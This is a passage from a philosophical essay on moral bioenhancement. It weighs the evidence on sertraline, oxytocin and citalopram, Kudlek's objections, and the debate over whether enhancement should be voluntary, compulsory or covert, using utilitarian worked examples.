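After one year, therapy alone had reduced antisocial behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations and cash alone had, if anything, increased it by 0.13. Among men who received both, antisocial behaviour was 0.25 standard deviations lower than among men who received neither, even though the separate effects add up to a slight increase. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the money allowed men to practise what they had learned, because for a few months they could eat, dress decently and pay for somewhere to sleep without stealing.

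After ten years, this pattern had disappeared. The separate effects added up to a reduction of about 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 for men who received both. The estimates are too imprecise to establish either pattern firmly, but Blattman and colleagues now doubt whether such programmes need the cash, even though the combination looked essential after one year.

The sertraline trial leaves the same question open for drugs and support, because all the men received support. If the support prevented a third of the violence, it may have left less for sertraline to prevent, and the drug might do more for men who had no other help. But the lower rate of domestic violence among men on sertraline, if it is real, would suggest that the drug can prevent violence that support does not. To find out, researchers would have to compare men given the drug, support, both or neither. Psychedelics need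 the same kind of trial, because their advocates usually want to combine them with therapy.

If neither of two means works without the other, it makes no sense to ask which is better. The drowning child too far out to reach from the beach needed both a boat and a lifeguard willing to row it. Once either was in place, supplying the other would have saved the child, so one could credit the whole rescue to the boat or to the lifeguard's motives.

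In such a case, moral bioenhancement could be part of the best policy without being, in Kudlek's phrase, "our best solution". Persson and Savulescu make this more modest claim when they say we should seek biomedical means "alongside the cognitive means". To support it, researchers would have to show that adding a drug to an existing programme is worthwhile. The sertraline trial tested such an addition and found no reduction in violent crime.

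## Whether stronger moral motives lead to better outcomes

Even if researchers developed a drug that made people more altruistic and more eager to be just, it might not produce the best outcome, because of Kudlek's three limits, which concern gut reactions, group loyalty and fairness. In the earlier formula, each limit would lower m, the share of harm that stronger motivation averts, or raise S, the harm that the policy itself causes.

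### Stronger common-sense morality

Kudlek notes that Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen dispositions that belong to common-sense morality. These dispositions work as quick, intuitive reactions, which tend to favour rights and duties, whereas careful reflection more often leads to utilitarian conclusions. Strengthening them would therefore tend to make people's judgements less utilitarian.

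Utilitarians allow people to harm someone if that produces more well-being overall, and they require everyone to promote the well-being of all sentient beings, even when that means great personal sacrifice. Most people reject both ideas. Suppose a dam is about to burst and drown five people in a village. An engineer can save them by opening a sluice, but this will flood a farmhouse and drown the man inside. If a drug strengthened her horror of killing, she might keep the sluice shut, and five people would die instead of one.

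Some evidence suggests that drugs can have this effect. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that, like sertraline, strengthens the effects of serotonin. The volunteers became more likely to condemn harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as when someone pushes a man to his death. *Oxytocin influences moral emotions and decisions, study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar result with a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin. People who took it felt more guilt and shame and were less willing to harm others, even when the harm could bring benefits.

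But few people ever face the engineer's choice, and a horror of harming others prevents much ordinary violence. If the drug made one engineer a year keep the sluice shut but also prevented ten murders, it would save a net six lives.

The argument also assumes that a drug would strengthen common-sense morality as a whole. Common-sense morality includes a duty to help people in need as well as a ban on killing them. Persson and Savulescu want to place more emphasis on some duties that people already recognize, especially those towards strangers and future generations. A man who starts giving 5% of his income to the poor instead of 1% is acting on a common-sense duty and also doing more of what utilitarians ask. Kudlek's first limit would be serious for a drug that mainly strengthened prohibitions, but much less so for one that mainly strengthened the duty to help.

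A policy is optimific if it produces the best outcome, whatever people think about ethics. Kudlek often asks instead whether enhanced people would reach the correct utilitarian judgement, but a nurse who finds utilitarianism monstrous may still do a lot of good by looking after her patients well.

### A parent who loves her child twice as much

The second limit is that a drug that strengthened people's natural sympathy for family and friends might leave strangers no better off, or even worse off. Kudlek worries that enhanced parents might prefer a small benefit for their own children to a massive one for many others. She also points out that the same enhancement would do good if it made negligent parents care more about their children.

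Both possibilities can be shown with one example. A mother gives her own well-being a weight of 1, her son's a weight of 0.4 and every other person's a weight of 0.1. A drug doubles the weight on her son to 0.8 and changes nothing else. She faces four choices:

- Reading her son a bedtime story costs her 3 units of well-being and gives him 6.
- Lying to move him up the waiting list for speech therapy costs her 1 unit, gives him 5 and costs the other children 24 in total.
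- Some spare money could buy him a new bicycle, worth 4 units to him, or pay for vaccines worth 25 to strangers.
- Giving up her choir to drive him to extra football coaching costs her 10 units and gives him 9.

Before taking the drug, she doesn't read to her son, because the story is worth 2.4 to her (0.4 × 6), less than the 3 units she gives up by reading it. Afterwards the story is worth 4.8 to her, so she reads it. But she also starts to lie about the waiting list, because her son's gain now counts for 4 and the drawbacks of lying for only 3.4. She also stops donating, because the value she places on the bicycle rises from 1.6 to 3.2, above the 2.5 she places on the vaccines.

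The table compares her with a more devoted mother, who starts with a weight of 0.6 on her son and ends with 1.2.

| Choice | Effect on total well-being | Neglectful mother (0.4 to 0.8) | Devoted mother (0.6 to 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a bedtime story | +3 each night | Starts | Already did |
| Lies about the waiting list | −20 | Starts | Starts |
| Buys the bicycle instead of vaccines | −21 | Starts | Starts |
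| Gives up the choir for coaching | −1 | Still doesn't | Starts |

If the neglectful mother reads to her son on 100 nights a year and faces each of the other choices once, the drug raises total well-being by 259 units. It does more good than harm as long as she reads on at least 14 nights. For the devoted mother, who was already reading to her son, the drug lowers total well-being by 42 units.

A mother's greater love for her son raises total well-being when he gains more than she gives up and nobody else loses much. It lowers the total when other people lose more than he gains, or when she values his well-being above her own and gives up more than he gains.

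The result would be different if the drug also doubled the neglectful mother's concern for everyone else. With a weight of 0.2 on strangers, she would read the story, leave the waiting list alone and keep paying for vaccines. The danger therefore comes from drugs that increase concern for only some people, and experiments can test whether real drugs do that.

### Oxytocin and parochial altruism

Kudlek says that studies of both oxytocin and serotonin have reported stronger favouritism towards people's own group. Psychologists call this favouritism parochial altruism when people make sacrifices for their group and may also attack outsiders. Most of the experiments used oxytocin, which plays a part in childbirth, breastfeeding and social bonding.

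In the best-known experiments, reported in *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010), Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave men oxytocin or a placebo and asked them to make decisions about money. In one game, each man could keep his money, put it into a pool that benefited his own group, or put it into a pool that also took money from a rival group. Men on oxytocin trusted their own group more and were more generous towards it. But they did not show more hatred or distrust of the rival group, according to *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism*.

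Their next paper, *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), included dilemmas in which Dutch men could sacrifice one person to save several. According to National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, the lone person had a Dutch, German or Arab name, and the others had no names. The name made no difference to men on placebo, but men on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name. Scientific American's *The Prejudice Hormone* concluded that the drug may contribute to bigotry as much as to harmony. De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin mainly increased favouritism towards the in-group and had a smaller effect on hostility to outsiders. A utilitarian would still object to the favouritism, because it made these men more willing to let several people die to spare one fellow countryman.

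In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012) then varied how much a rival group's aggression would cost the player and how much it would cost his fellow members. Oxytocin made men less cooperative towards rivals when members of their own group were vulnerable. The mother who lies about the waiting list behaves similarly.

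A much larger experiment complicates the evidence. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019) divided 480 men into 80 contests, each between three attackers and three defenders. In each of 30 rounds, every man received 20 units and decided how much to spend on fighting. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, everyone kept what he had not spent. All six men took oxytocin in half of the contests and a placebo in the other half.

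Oxytocin did not make the attackers peaceful. They won about a quarter of the rounds in both conditions. But when they had to decide at the same time as their partners, without seeing their partners' choices, attackers on oxytocin were better at holding back against rivals who had recently defended themselves strongly and at striking when the defence looked weak, and they wasted less on failed attacks.

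Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that oxytocin can help a group prosper at outsiders' expense, but in this game oxytocin also left more money overall. The men lost whatever they spent, and a victory only transferred money from one side to the other, so the six men together kept 120 units minus their spending. Spending averaged 6.28 units a man with oxytocin and 7.08 with placebo, which left about 82 units a round instead of 78. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and real wars destroy far more than the attackers spend on them. Still, an experiment can show in-group loyalty without showing that total well-being would fall.

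### How well the findings have held up

*Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier results on oxytocin and group conflict as inconsistent. Some researchers found more aggression towards outsiders, and others found less. Most had tested only men, so Cherki and colleagues recruited 204 Israeli students, half of them women. Pairs of students played 30 rounds against other pairs. Each student could keep 2 units or invest them, and if one pair had more investors, both its members received 5 units.

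Oxytocin had no clear overall effect on how often people invested. The odds of investing were 23% lower with oxytocin, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% lower to 18% higher. Women invested less often on oxytocin, while men on average were unaffected. Among men on placebo, those whose testosterone rose during the game invested more, but this link disappeared with oxytocin. Cherki and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and acknowledge that they had little power to detect small interactions, so the findings about sex and testosterone need confirmation.

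Other researchers have found that oxytocin can benefit outsiders. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites an experiment in which the hormone increased empathy for the pain of people in another group. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, Terris, Beavin and colleagues (2018) measured naturally produced oxytocin in the blood of 399 people before and after a task that drew attention to their group. Those whose oxytocin rose made equally good offers to insiders and outsiders in a bargaining game, although they still favoured insiders when making one-sided gifts. The researchers did not assign the rise in oxytocin at random, so it may have been more common in people who were already fair-minded.

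Another reason for caution is that a related finding, that oxytocin increases trust, has often failed to replicate. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that 45% of men on oxytocin entrusted all their money to a stranger, compared with 21% of men on placebo. By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate the effect, according to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. *Oxytocin and Trust* then described a test of 677 men in Germany and Belgium by a team that included the original paper's senior author. The team concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Charlotte Kroll and colleagues also found no meaningful effect in a registered report.

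Oxytocin may still affect some people. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) registered their plan in advance and recruited 359 people who were not very trusting. They report in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* that oxytocin increased these people's trust by about 15%. When they added 219 similar people from an earlier sample, the estimate was 16.9%. The University of Zurich says the researchers don't yet know why the effect occurs or whether it occurs in women.

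The failed replications tested trust in a stranger, not favouritism towards a group, so they do not refute De Dreu's results. But those results also came from studies in which people took oxytocin, and most such studies were too small to detect or rule out a wide range of effects, according to *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered*. We can reasonably treat parochial altruism as a risk that any trial of an altruism drug should measure, but we can't assume that every such drug would cause it.

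The evidence on serotonin mostly concerns aversion to harm. In an experiment that Crockett and colleagues published in 2015, people on placebo would pay about 35p to avoid an electric shock themselves and 44p to spare an anonymous stranger. On the serotonin drug citalopram, they would pay about 60p and 73p. This was good for the stranger. But with either pill, people would pay about 1.2 times as much to spare the stranger as to spare themselves, so citalopram seems to have made them dislike shocks to anyone more, without making them more altruistic.

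Some biomedical interventions might even weaken favouritism. Darby and Pascual-Leone list an experiment in which a weak current over the middle of the prefrontal cortex reduced racial bias on a test of automatic associations. In another experiment they list, magnetic pulses over the right side of the brain made people punish outsiders less.

### Justice at the expense of well-being

Persson and Savulescu trace the sense of justice to reciprocity, in which people return good for good and harm for harm. They expect a stronger sense of justice to help correct favouritism, but Kudlek doubts that it would. Someone who feels strongly that people should get what they deserve may refuse to do what would help most. Kudlek concludes that a stronger sense of justice would serve utilitarian ends only by chance.

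That conclusion is too strong. When people share money, a fairer split also tends to increase well-being, because the same sum does more for someone who has less. An extra £100 might add 1 unit of well-being for a millionaire and 10 for someone who can't pay her heating bill. If a stronger sense of justice makes the millionaire feel that he ought to pay more tax for her benefit, total well-being will usually rise.

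Stronger moral motives often fail to produce better outcomes when people decide how to punish. Suppose that a two-year prison sentence deters burglary as well as a five-year sentence would, and that a certain burglar would not reoffend after two years. Keeping him in prison for three more years lowers his welfare by 30 units and that of taxpayers by 10. If his victims gain 5 units from the satisfaction of seeing him punished longer, total welfare still falls by 35. Voters who feel more strongly that criminals should get what they deserve might still insist on the longer sentence.

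Punishment can also do good by deterring people from harming the group. In the herdsmen example, an extra cow brought its owner 10 units but lost the whole group 20, so preventing it saved 10. If the other herdsmen can deter him by threatening to shun him, the threat is worthwhile as long as it leads to losses of less than 10 units for each cow it prevents. Their desire to punish might be too weak to save the pasture, or so strong that it starts a feud that does more harm than losing the grass would.

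Psychologists use the ultimatum game to study the desire to punish. One player proposes how to share some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who turns down £2 out of £10 gives up £2 to deprive the other player of £8. Darby and Pascual-Leone describe experiments in which stimulating the right prefrontal cortex made people accept unfair offers more often, by about 35% with magnetic pulses and 21% with a weak current. The stimulation did not change how unfair people thought the offers were. In Crockett's 2010 experiment, citalopram also made people less likely to reject unfair offers.

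These results suggest that judging something unfair is partly separate from wanting to punish it. An intervention might therefore make people share more fairly without making them more vengeful, although nobody has demonstrated one. The results also show that a single drug can affect Kudlek's limits in opposite ways. Citalopram moved people away from the utilitarian answer in dilemmas about killing, but made them less willing to destroy money for the sake of fairness.

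Kudlek thinks that enhancing altruism and justice together could make matters worse, because people would feel a sharper conflict between them. The conflict might distress people, but it wouldn't necessarily change what they did. If sympathy pulls a magistrate towards leniency with a strength of 3 and justice pulls her towards severity with a strength of 2, doubling both still leaves her lenient. Strengthening both would help her resist self-interest when both opposed it, for example if someone offered her a bribe.

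### Agar's argument from imbalance

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that real drugs would strengthen moral motives unevenly. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, he accepts that we can coherently imagine an intervention that would give everyone the outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, but he doubts that any pill or injection will directly produce better moral judgement. In a later paper, he argues that biomedical means would probably strengthen some of the things that contribute to moral judgement and leave others unchanged, whereas long reflection tends to improve them together. He therefore thinks it "almost inevitable" that trying to make people's moral motivation significantly stronger would make them morally worse.

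Strengthening one moral motive could make a person's decisions worse. For example, a teacher marking exams may feel sorry for a struggling pupil but also want to be fair to the others, and together these feelings lead her to the right mark. If a drug doubled only her sympathy, she would mark the pupil too generously, because her feelings were well balanced to begin with. The same drug might improve the judgment of a colleague who marks harshly because he has hardly any sympathy.

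Agar's argument therefore works only if people's moral feelings are already close to the right balance, which Persson and Savulescu deny. They think most people resemble the harsh teacher in their attitude to strangers and future generations. Raising one motive from a very low level can reduce an imbalance.

Agar's worry is more convincing when a government gives the same drug to everyone. Suppose that 60 people in every 100 have too little sympathy and would each do 2 more units of good after taking the drug, while the other 40 would end up with too much sympathy and each do 4 units of harm. The drug would improve most people but leave the group 40 units worse off. If doctors could give it only to the 60, it would add 120 units of good. A recent experiment suggests that people can respond very differently to the same dose. In *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on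 their childhood experiences*, Dolan (2026) reports that oxytocin increased donations among people who had experienced more adversity as children.

Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, considered a similar worry raised by John Harris. Douglas agreed that most emotions need fine-tuning. Violent impulses are usually bad, but they may help someone who has to stop an assault in the street. He also gave an example in which fine-tuning hardly matters. James is a judge who knows that his racist upbringing makes him harsher towards African-American defendants, and a drug would reduce this bias. James would lose nothing he needs, because racial aversion contributes nothing useful to sentencing.

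History gives some support to both sides. Douglas recalls twentieth-century lobotomies and the work of José Delgado, a physiologist who stopped a charging bull by electrically stimulating its brain. In 1969, Delgado proposed using such methods to make people kinder, and within months other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots. But parents have always tried to shape their children's feelings directly, by punishing cruelty and rewarding sharing, and this doesn't usually make children worse.

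Douglas concluded that it would take a detailed historical study to show that such attempts typically lead to moral decline. Calling this decline "almost inevitable" therefore goes beyond the evidence. But anyone who says that a policy would produce the best outcome still has to show that the improvements would outweigh the mistakes.

### The best motives to have

Persson and Savulescu can reply to all these worries with a two-level theory. In a passage that Kudlek quotes, they describe a "ground level of true consequentialist principles" about universal benevolence and justice. They say the common-sense principles above this level, such as the rule against lying to a friend, are "literally false" but that people should accept them because doing so has good results. If common-sense motives generally work like this, strengthening them need not conflict with maximizing well-being.

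This is a good reason for having such motives, but it doesn't show that they should be stronger. The devoted mother's love for her son may do more good than any replacement would, yet doubling it made the outcome 42 units worse. Persson and Savulescu say that common-sense morality should be "somewhat revised", so the argument depends on which revisions a drug would make.

In *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), the philosopher Robert Adams judged motives by how much well-being comes from having them. He showed that the best motives may lead to acts that are not the best. He imagined Jack, an art lover who visits the cathedral at Chartres and stays all day instead of just the morning. Jack will miss his dinner and have to drive for hours in the dark, and some of the carvings he stops to study are not worth the trouble. He would have left earlier if he had cared more about maximizing well-being,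 but then he would have cared less about the cathedral and probably enjoyed the whole visit less.

Derek Parfit made a similar point about love in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His character Clare can give her own child a benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she helps her child because she loves him. A direct utilitarian must say that she acts wrongly. But Clare could have acted otherwise only if she had loved her child less, and that might have made things worse overall. Parfit called such cases "blameless wrongdoing", because she acts on a motive it would be wrong for her to give up.

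Parfit also imagined a world of "pure do-gooders", who always try to do whatever would make the outcome best. He thought this world might be worse than one where people had other strong desires, because so much happiness comes from loving particular people and caring about one's own work. If the mother gave everyone a weight of 1, she might take an evening job and donate her wages instead of reading to her son. Strangers would benefit, but her son would grow up with less of her time because she could always do more good elsewhere.

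Even so, the best motives are probably more benevolent than most people's are now. As long as saving a stranger's life remains so cheap, many parents could do more good by caring much more about strangers while still loving their children. In the example, the neglectful mother needs only a little more concern for strangers to avoid the harm that the drug would otherwise cause. If the weight she gives them rose from 0.1 to 0.13, she would leave the waiting list alone and keep paying for vaccines, even if her love for her son doubled. The devoted mother would need a weight of about 0.21 to do the same.

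Kudlek suggests that enhancing people's reasoning along with their motives might achieve this. Better reasoning could help a mother recognize that the other children on the list matter as much as her own, just as it can help people see that race and sex are not good grounds for treating others differently. But Kudlek's objection to cognitive enhancement also applies here, since the mother might accept that the other children matter equally and still lie to get her son ahead of them. The combination would work only if better reasoning changed what she cared about as well as what she believed.

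Kudlek expects indirect utilitarians to favour the policy more than direct ones, but the two differ less than this suggests about whether a government should introduce it. A direct utilitarian would judge that decision by all its consequences, including everything people later did because of their new motives. She would approve of giving the drug to the neglectful mother, since it adds 259 units, but would still condemn the lie about the waiting list. A motive utilitarian would approve of the mother's new motives for the same reason. The two could judge her individual acts differently and still agree about whether to give her the drug.

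Direct and indirect utilitarians can disagree about a motive that would do good only if nearly everyone had it. In Douglas's fishing example, Jack's willingness to keep agreements led the selfish Jim to overfish, but the fishery would have been safe if both men had been willing to keep them. An indirect utilitarian who asks which motives would be best if everyone adopted them could therefore endorse a drug that made people keep their agreements. A direct utilitarian would first have to know whether people like Jim would take it.

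## Who would be reached, and whether it must be compulsory

People like Jim, who gain from other people's honesty, have little reason to take a drug that would stop them cheating. If they refuse it, the policy has less reach (r in the earlier formula). Reach depends on how much harm the recipients would otherwise do, not on how many there are. If every nurse in a city took the drug and every loan shark refused it, the programme's reach would be very low despite the large number of recipients.

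### A few people commit most of the violence

Violent crime is heavily concentrated among a few people. In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) studied 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 and counted their convictions for violence from 1973 to 2004. Just under 4% had at least one conviction. The 1% of the population with three or more accounted for 63% of all convictions, and the 0.1% with at least 11 accounted for about 20%.

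These figures leave out sexual offences and first-generation immigrants, and they count convictions rather than crimes. The police may be quicker to suspect someone with a record, which would make violence look more concentrated than it is. But even a much weaker concentration would make a large difference to a voluntary programme.

Suppose that 1% of people cause 60% of the preventable harm. A government offers everyone a free drug, and 10% of this dangerous group take it, along with 50% of everyone else. About half the population is now morally enhanced, but the reach is only 26%, with 6 percentage points from the dangerous group (10% of 60%) and 20 from everyone else (50% of 40%). In the earlier example, stronger motivation could avert 300 units of harm, and the drug reduced the recipients' part of it by a fifth. With a reach of 26%, the drug would avert 15.6 units, less than the 20 units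 lost to side effects and expense.

If the government instead persuaded half of the dangerous group to take the drug and gave it to nobody else, the reach would be 30%. It would avert 18 units of harm by treating one person in 200. With the same side effects and expense per person, their total would fall to about 0.2 units, leaving a net benefit of 17.8, slightly more than the 17 from street lighting. The government could spend up to about five times as much on each person before street lighting became the better policy again.

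Nobody knows who belongs to the dangerous group until its members have hurt someone. Falk and colleagues calculate that stopping every violent career after the third conviction would prevent 53% of the convictions. That figure is too high because it includes the first three convictions of everyone who went on to a fourth. Without those, the reduction calculated from their data is 32%.

| Violence stops after | People affected | Share of population | Convictions prevented |
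|---|---|---|---|
| First conviction | 93,642 | 3.9% | 60% |
| Second conviction | 41,257 | 1.7% | 42% |
| Third conviction | 24,342 | 1.0% | 32% |

Even a perfect drug that courts imposed after a third conviction would therefore prevent less than a third of the convictions. Imposing it after the first would prevent 60%, but more than half of the people treated would never have had a second conviction. Falk and colleagues think it is easier to defend restricting the autonomy of people who have repeatedly been violent than that of people who merely seem likely to be violent.

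Many offenders have volunteered for treatment, and keeping them in it may be harder than getting them to start. Nearly all the robbers and drug dealers who were offered therapy in Liberia turned up at first, and hundreds of violent offenders in New South Wales agreed to try sertraline, although most of them stopped taking it within a year. Many writers nevertheless assume that dangerous people would never volunteer. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, attributes to Persson and Savulescu the view that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to take it willingly. This is plausible for someone planning a nuclear war, but less so for ordinary violent offenders.

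Other harms are spread more evenly. Nearly everyone in a rich country adds to climate change, but a voluntary programme that reached half the population could still prevent little of the harm, because the volunteers might be people who would have made the same choices without it. If everyone who took the drug before the imaginary referendum already supported the carbon tax, the result would stay the same, however many of them there were.

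### Catastrophes that one person could cause

Voluntary enhancement looks weakest when a single person could do enormous damage. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one in a given year is about 63%. If 900 of them took a drug that made them harmless, the other 100 would still pose a risk of about 10% a year, or about 63% over ten years.

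Now suppose technology spreads and there are 10,000 such people. If the drug again made 90% of them harmless, 1,000 would be left and the yearly risk would be 63%, the same as it was with the original 1,000 before anyone took the drug. To keep the risk below 1% a year, the programme could miss no more than ten people. It would need to reach 99.9% of the 10,000, compared with 99% of the original 1,000.

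This is the best argument for making enhancement compulsory, but compulsion would greatly reduce the risk only with wide coverage and a strong drug. A government can compel only people within its borders. If 40 of the 1,000 dangerous people lived in one country, enhancing all 40 would reduce the world's yearly risk only from 63% to 62%. If all 1,000 took a drug that made each of them a fifth less dangerous, the risk would still be 55%.

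### From compulsion to secrecy

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Parker Crutchfield argues for compulsion from three premises. The first is that the cost of ultimate harm is "indefinitely high", so any measure that prevented it would be worth taking. The second is that moral bioenhancement is necessary to prevent ultimate harm, because a single person will soon be able to cause it. The third is that the intervention is safe and effective. He concludes that, if all three are true, everyone ought to have the intervention whether they want it or not. He takes most of this argument from Persson and Savulescu, and he assumes the second and third premises without defending them.

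Crutchfield admits that people could dispute the first premise, and he does not apply it consistently himself. He thinks a 50% chance of ultimate harm would be enough to justify starting the programme, but a 0.1% chance seems too low. If ultimate harm were infinitely bad, any chance above zero would be enough.

Treating the loss as infinite also makes it impossible to compare policies. Suppose the drug would lower the chance of ultimate harm by 1 percentage point and better laboratory security would lower it by 3. One hundredth and three hundredths of an infinite loss are both infinite, so the two policies have the same expected benefit. The premise favours a world grain reserve or a compulsory ethics course just as strongly, provided each has some chance of working. If the loss is instead very large but finite, such as the deaths of eight billion people, the drug would save an expected 80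 million lives and laboratory security 240 million. The government should then choose laboratory security unless it has some other enormous disadvantage.

Crutchfield avoids this comparison by assuming that nothing would work without the drug. He points out that the alternative is a patchwork of programmes to control weapons, slow climate change, restrain dictators and prevent laboratory accidents, and he doubts that this would be easier to run. He may be right, but that difficulty would not make the programmes impossible. Most of them would also be needed alongside the drug. Crutchfield counts a large meteor strike as a possible cause of ultimate harm, and improving people's motives would not stop one.

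Crutchfield adds that a compulsory programme should also be secret. Officials might put the drug in the water supply, in vaccines or in the ventilation of public buildings. He compares two programmes in which children receive the enhancement with their routine vaccinations. In the open version, families know about it. Some refuse, others miss their appointments, and the state has to fine, isolate or imprison those who keep refusing. Some who comply are unhappy because they know the state is changing them against their will. In the secret version, only a few officials know, so nobody refuses or has to be punished. He concludes that secrecy is better for well-being, liberty, equality and fairness, although it is worse for transparency and could damage trust.

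Some people would still miss out, such as members of isolated tribes. Crutchfield is not worried about them, because they have no access to the materials or information needed to destroy the world.

He claims only that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should be secret. He acknowledges that someone could accept this claim and conclude that a compulsory programme would be unacceptable because a secret one would be.

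### How much would secrecy add?

Crutchfield relies on public health ethics, which already allows governments to restrict liberty to prevent harm. Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, doubts that those standards apply. On his view, officials may restrict liberty to prevent harm only if they can identify the specific harm and how it would come about, and have direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the restriction. An infectious disease can meet these conditions, but "ultimate harm" covers threats ranging from engineered viruses to climate change, and nobody knows which will happen or when.

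Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, replies that these conditions would rule out many accepted policies. Governments tax tobacco even though they cannot say which smokers will fall ill, and the illness may be decades away. Doctors isolate patients with a new disease before anyone knows how it spreads. This is a good objection to the conditions as strict rules. But the governments had evidence linking smoking to cancer, and the doctors had evidence that patients were falling ill, whereas nobody has evidence that any drug would make a catastrophe less likely.

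In *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, Savić (2025) also denies that moral enhancement through the water supply would count as public health, even if it used medicines to benefit everyone. This classification matters less to a utilitarian, who would judge the programme by its consequences.

Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, grants that the public health standards apply and asks how much more dangerous the world would be if an open programme missed more people than a secret one. He imagines that the British government had disguised Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. In the summer of 2021, only 3% of people in the UK were refusing the Covid vaccine, so secrecy would have added little protection, and discovery could have been disastrous.

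In the example with 1,000 dangerous people, the yearly risk of catastrophe under an open programme would be about 3% if 3% of them refused, and 26% if 30% did. A low refusal rate in the general population is not very reassuring, because the people who refuse may be the most dangerous. Austin-Eames recommends that researchers estimate both how many people would refuse and how likely those people are to cause a catastrophe.

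They would also have to estimate the chance of discovery. A secret programme would need the cooperation of manufacturers, doctors and officials in many countries. If it began with children, it would have to run for decades before most adults had received the drug. Even if the chance of exposure were only 5% a year, the programme would have just over a one in three chance of staying secret for 20 years. Austin-Eames expects that exposure could lead to riots and terrorism, and might make people suspicious of ordinary vaccines. Crutchfield had already accepted that exposure could destabilize society, but argued that ultimate harm would too. His reply is relevant only to the extent that secrecy makes ultimate harm less likely.

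Crutchfield also assumes that knowing about the programme would make people unhappy. Austin-Eames points out that many might be pleased to become better parents and friends, and to expect less crime and racism, but nobody has asked enough people to find out how they would react.

Zambrano also objects on grounds of autonomy, arguing that people who know about the drug can examine their new desires and reject them. Crutchfield answers that if people could reject them, the drug would not work. He compares its influence to an optical illusion in which two identical grey squares look different against different backgrounds, even after someone explains the trick. Austin-Eames agrees with Crutchfield that people may be unable to reject deeply held desires, but he thinks an open programme still respects autonomy better than a covert one because people can refuse to take part and accept the penalty.

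Crutchfield claims that awareness of the enhancement would defeat it. If he is right, voluntary enhancement would fail even if everyone signed up, because volunteers would know they were taking it. The evidence on existing drugs does not suggest this. People with ADHD appear to have lower conviction rates when they take medication, even though they know they are taking it.

### The case for volunteers

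Vojin Rakić, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, is the main defender of voluntary enhancement. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), he agrees with Persson and Savulescu that moral bioenhancement is important but objects to forcing it on people. *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), which he wrote with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, goes further and argues that illiberal ways of saving humanity already do people a degree of "existential harm" by taking away their freedom. How much that freedom is worth is a question about the policy's costs, but Rakić also has an argument about whether compulsion would work.

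Rakić thinks that oxytocin can improve people morally only if they reflect on what they are doing, and that compulsion undermines this reflection. If so, forcing people to take a drug could raise its reach but lower its effectiveness. In the earlier example, the drug averted 30 units of harm with a reach of 0.5. If compulsion raised the reach to 0.9 but halved the drug's effectiveness, it would avert only 27 units, before counting any harm from enforcement. His argument is most plausible for drugs that people would combine with therapy, as advocates of psychedelics propose, and less plausible for a drug that just makes people slower to lose their temper.

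The philosopher Walter Glannon doubts that volunteers would be enough. In *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem* (2018), he argues that a majority of people would have to cooperate for moral enhancement to reduce harm on the scale that Persson and Savulescu want. Healthy people would first have to accept the risks of testing the drugs. Each person could reasonably prefer to let others take the drug while enjoying the safer society that resulted.

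This describes some harms but not others. If a man takes a drug and stops hitting his wife, she benefits even if nobody else takes it. In the herdsmen example, each extra cow that someone gives up saves 10 units of value overall, whatever the other herdsmen do. A majority is essential only when nothing improves until enough people have changed, as in a referendum. Enhancing a majority would be far from enough to prevent a catastrophe that one person could cause.

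Governments and employers could also encourage people to volunteer for moral enhancement. A commenter on Alexander Andersson's blog post *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* imagines that banks, hospitals and police forces prefer to hire people who have taken a proven moral drug. Ambitious people who think they are already good enough would then take it to get the certificate. As more of them did so, jobs would become harder to get without one, and the pressure on everyone else would grow. Those who took the drug would be better motivated at home and when voting as well as at work.

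Such incentives could improve the conduct of bankers and politicians, who can do a great deal of harm without breaking the law. They would probably have little effect on a persistent violent offender with no prospect of such a job. According to another comment, employers might also pay for the wrong traits. For example, a company may want loyal staff, who may be less likely to report that it is poisoning a river.

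### People whom enhancement might make more dangerous

Enhancement may also make some of the people it reaches more dangerous. Torres (2017) argues in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that it could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious people but significantly increase the threat from others. Jane, the would-be terrorist in Kudlek's example, would become a greater threat if a stronger sense of justice made her more devoted to her cause.

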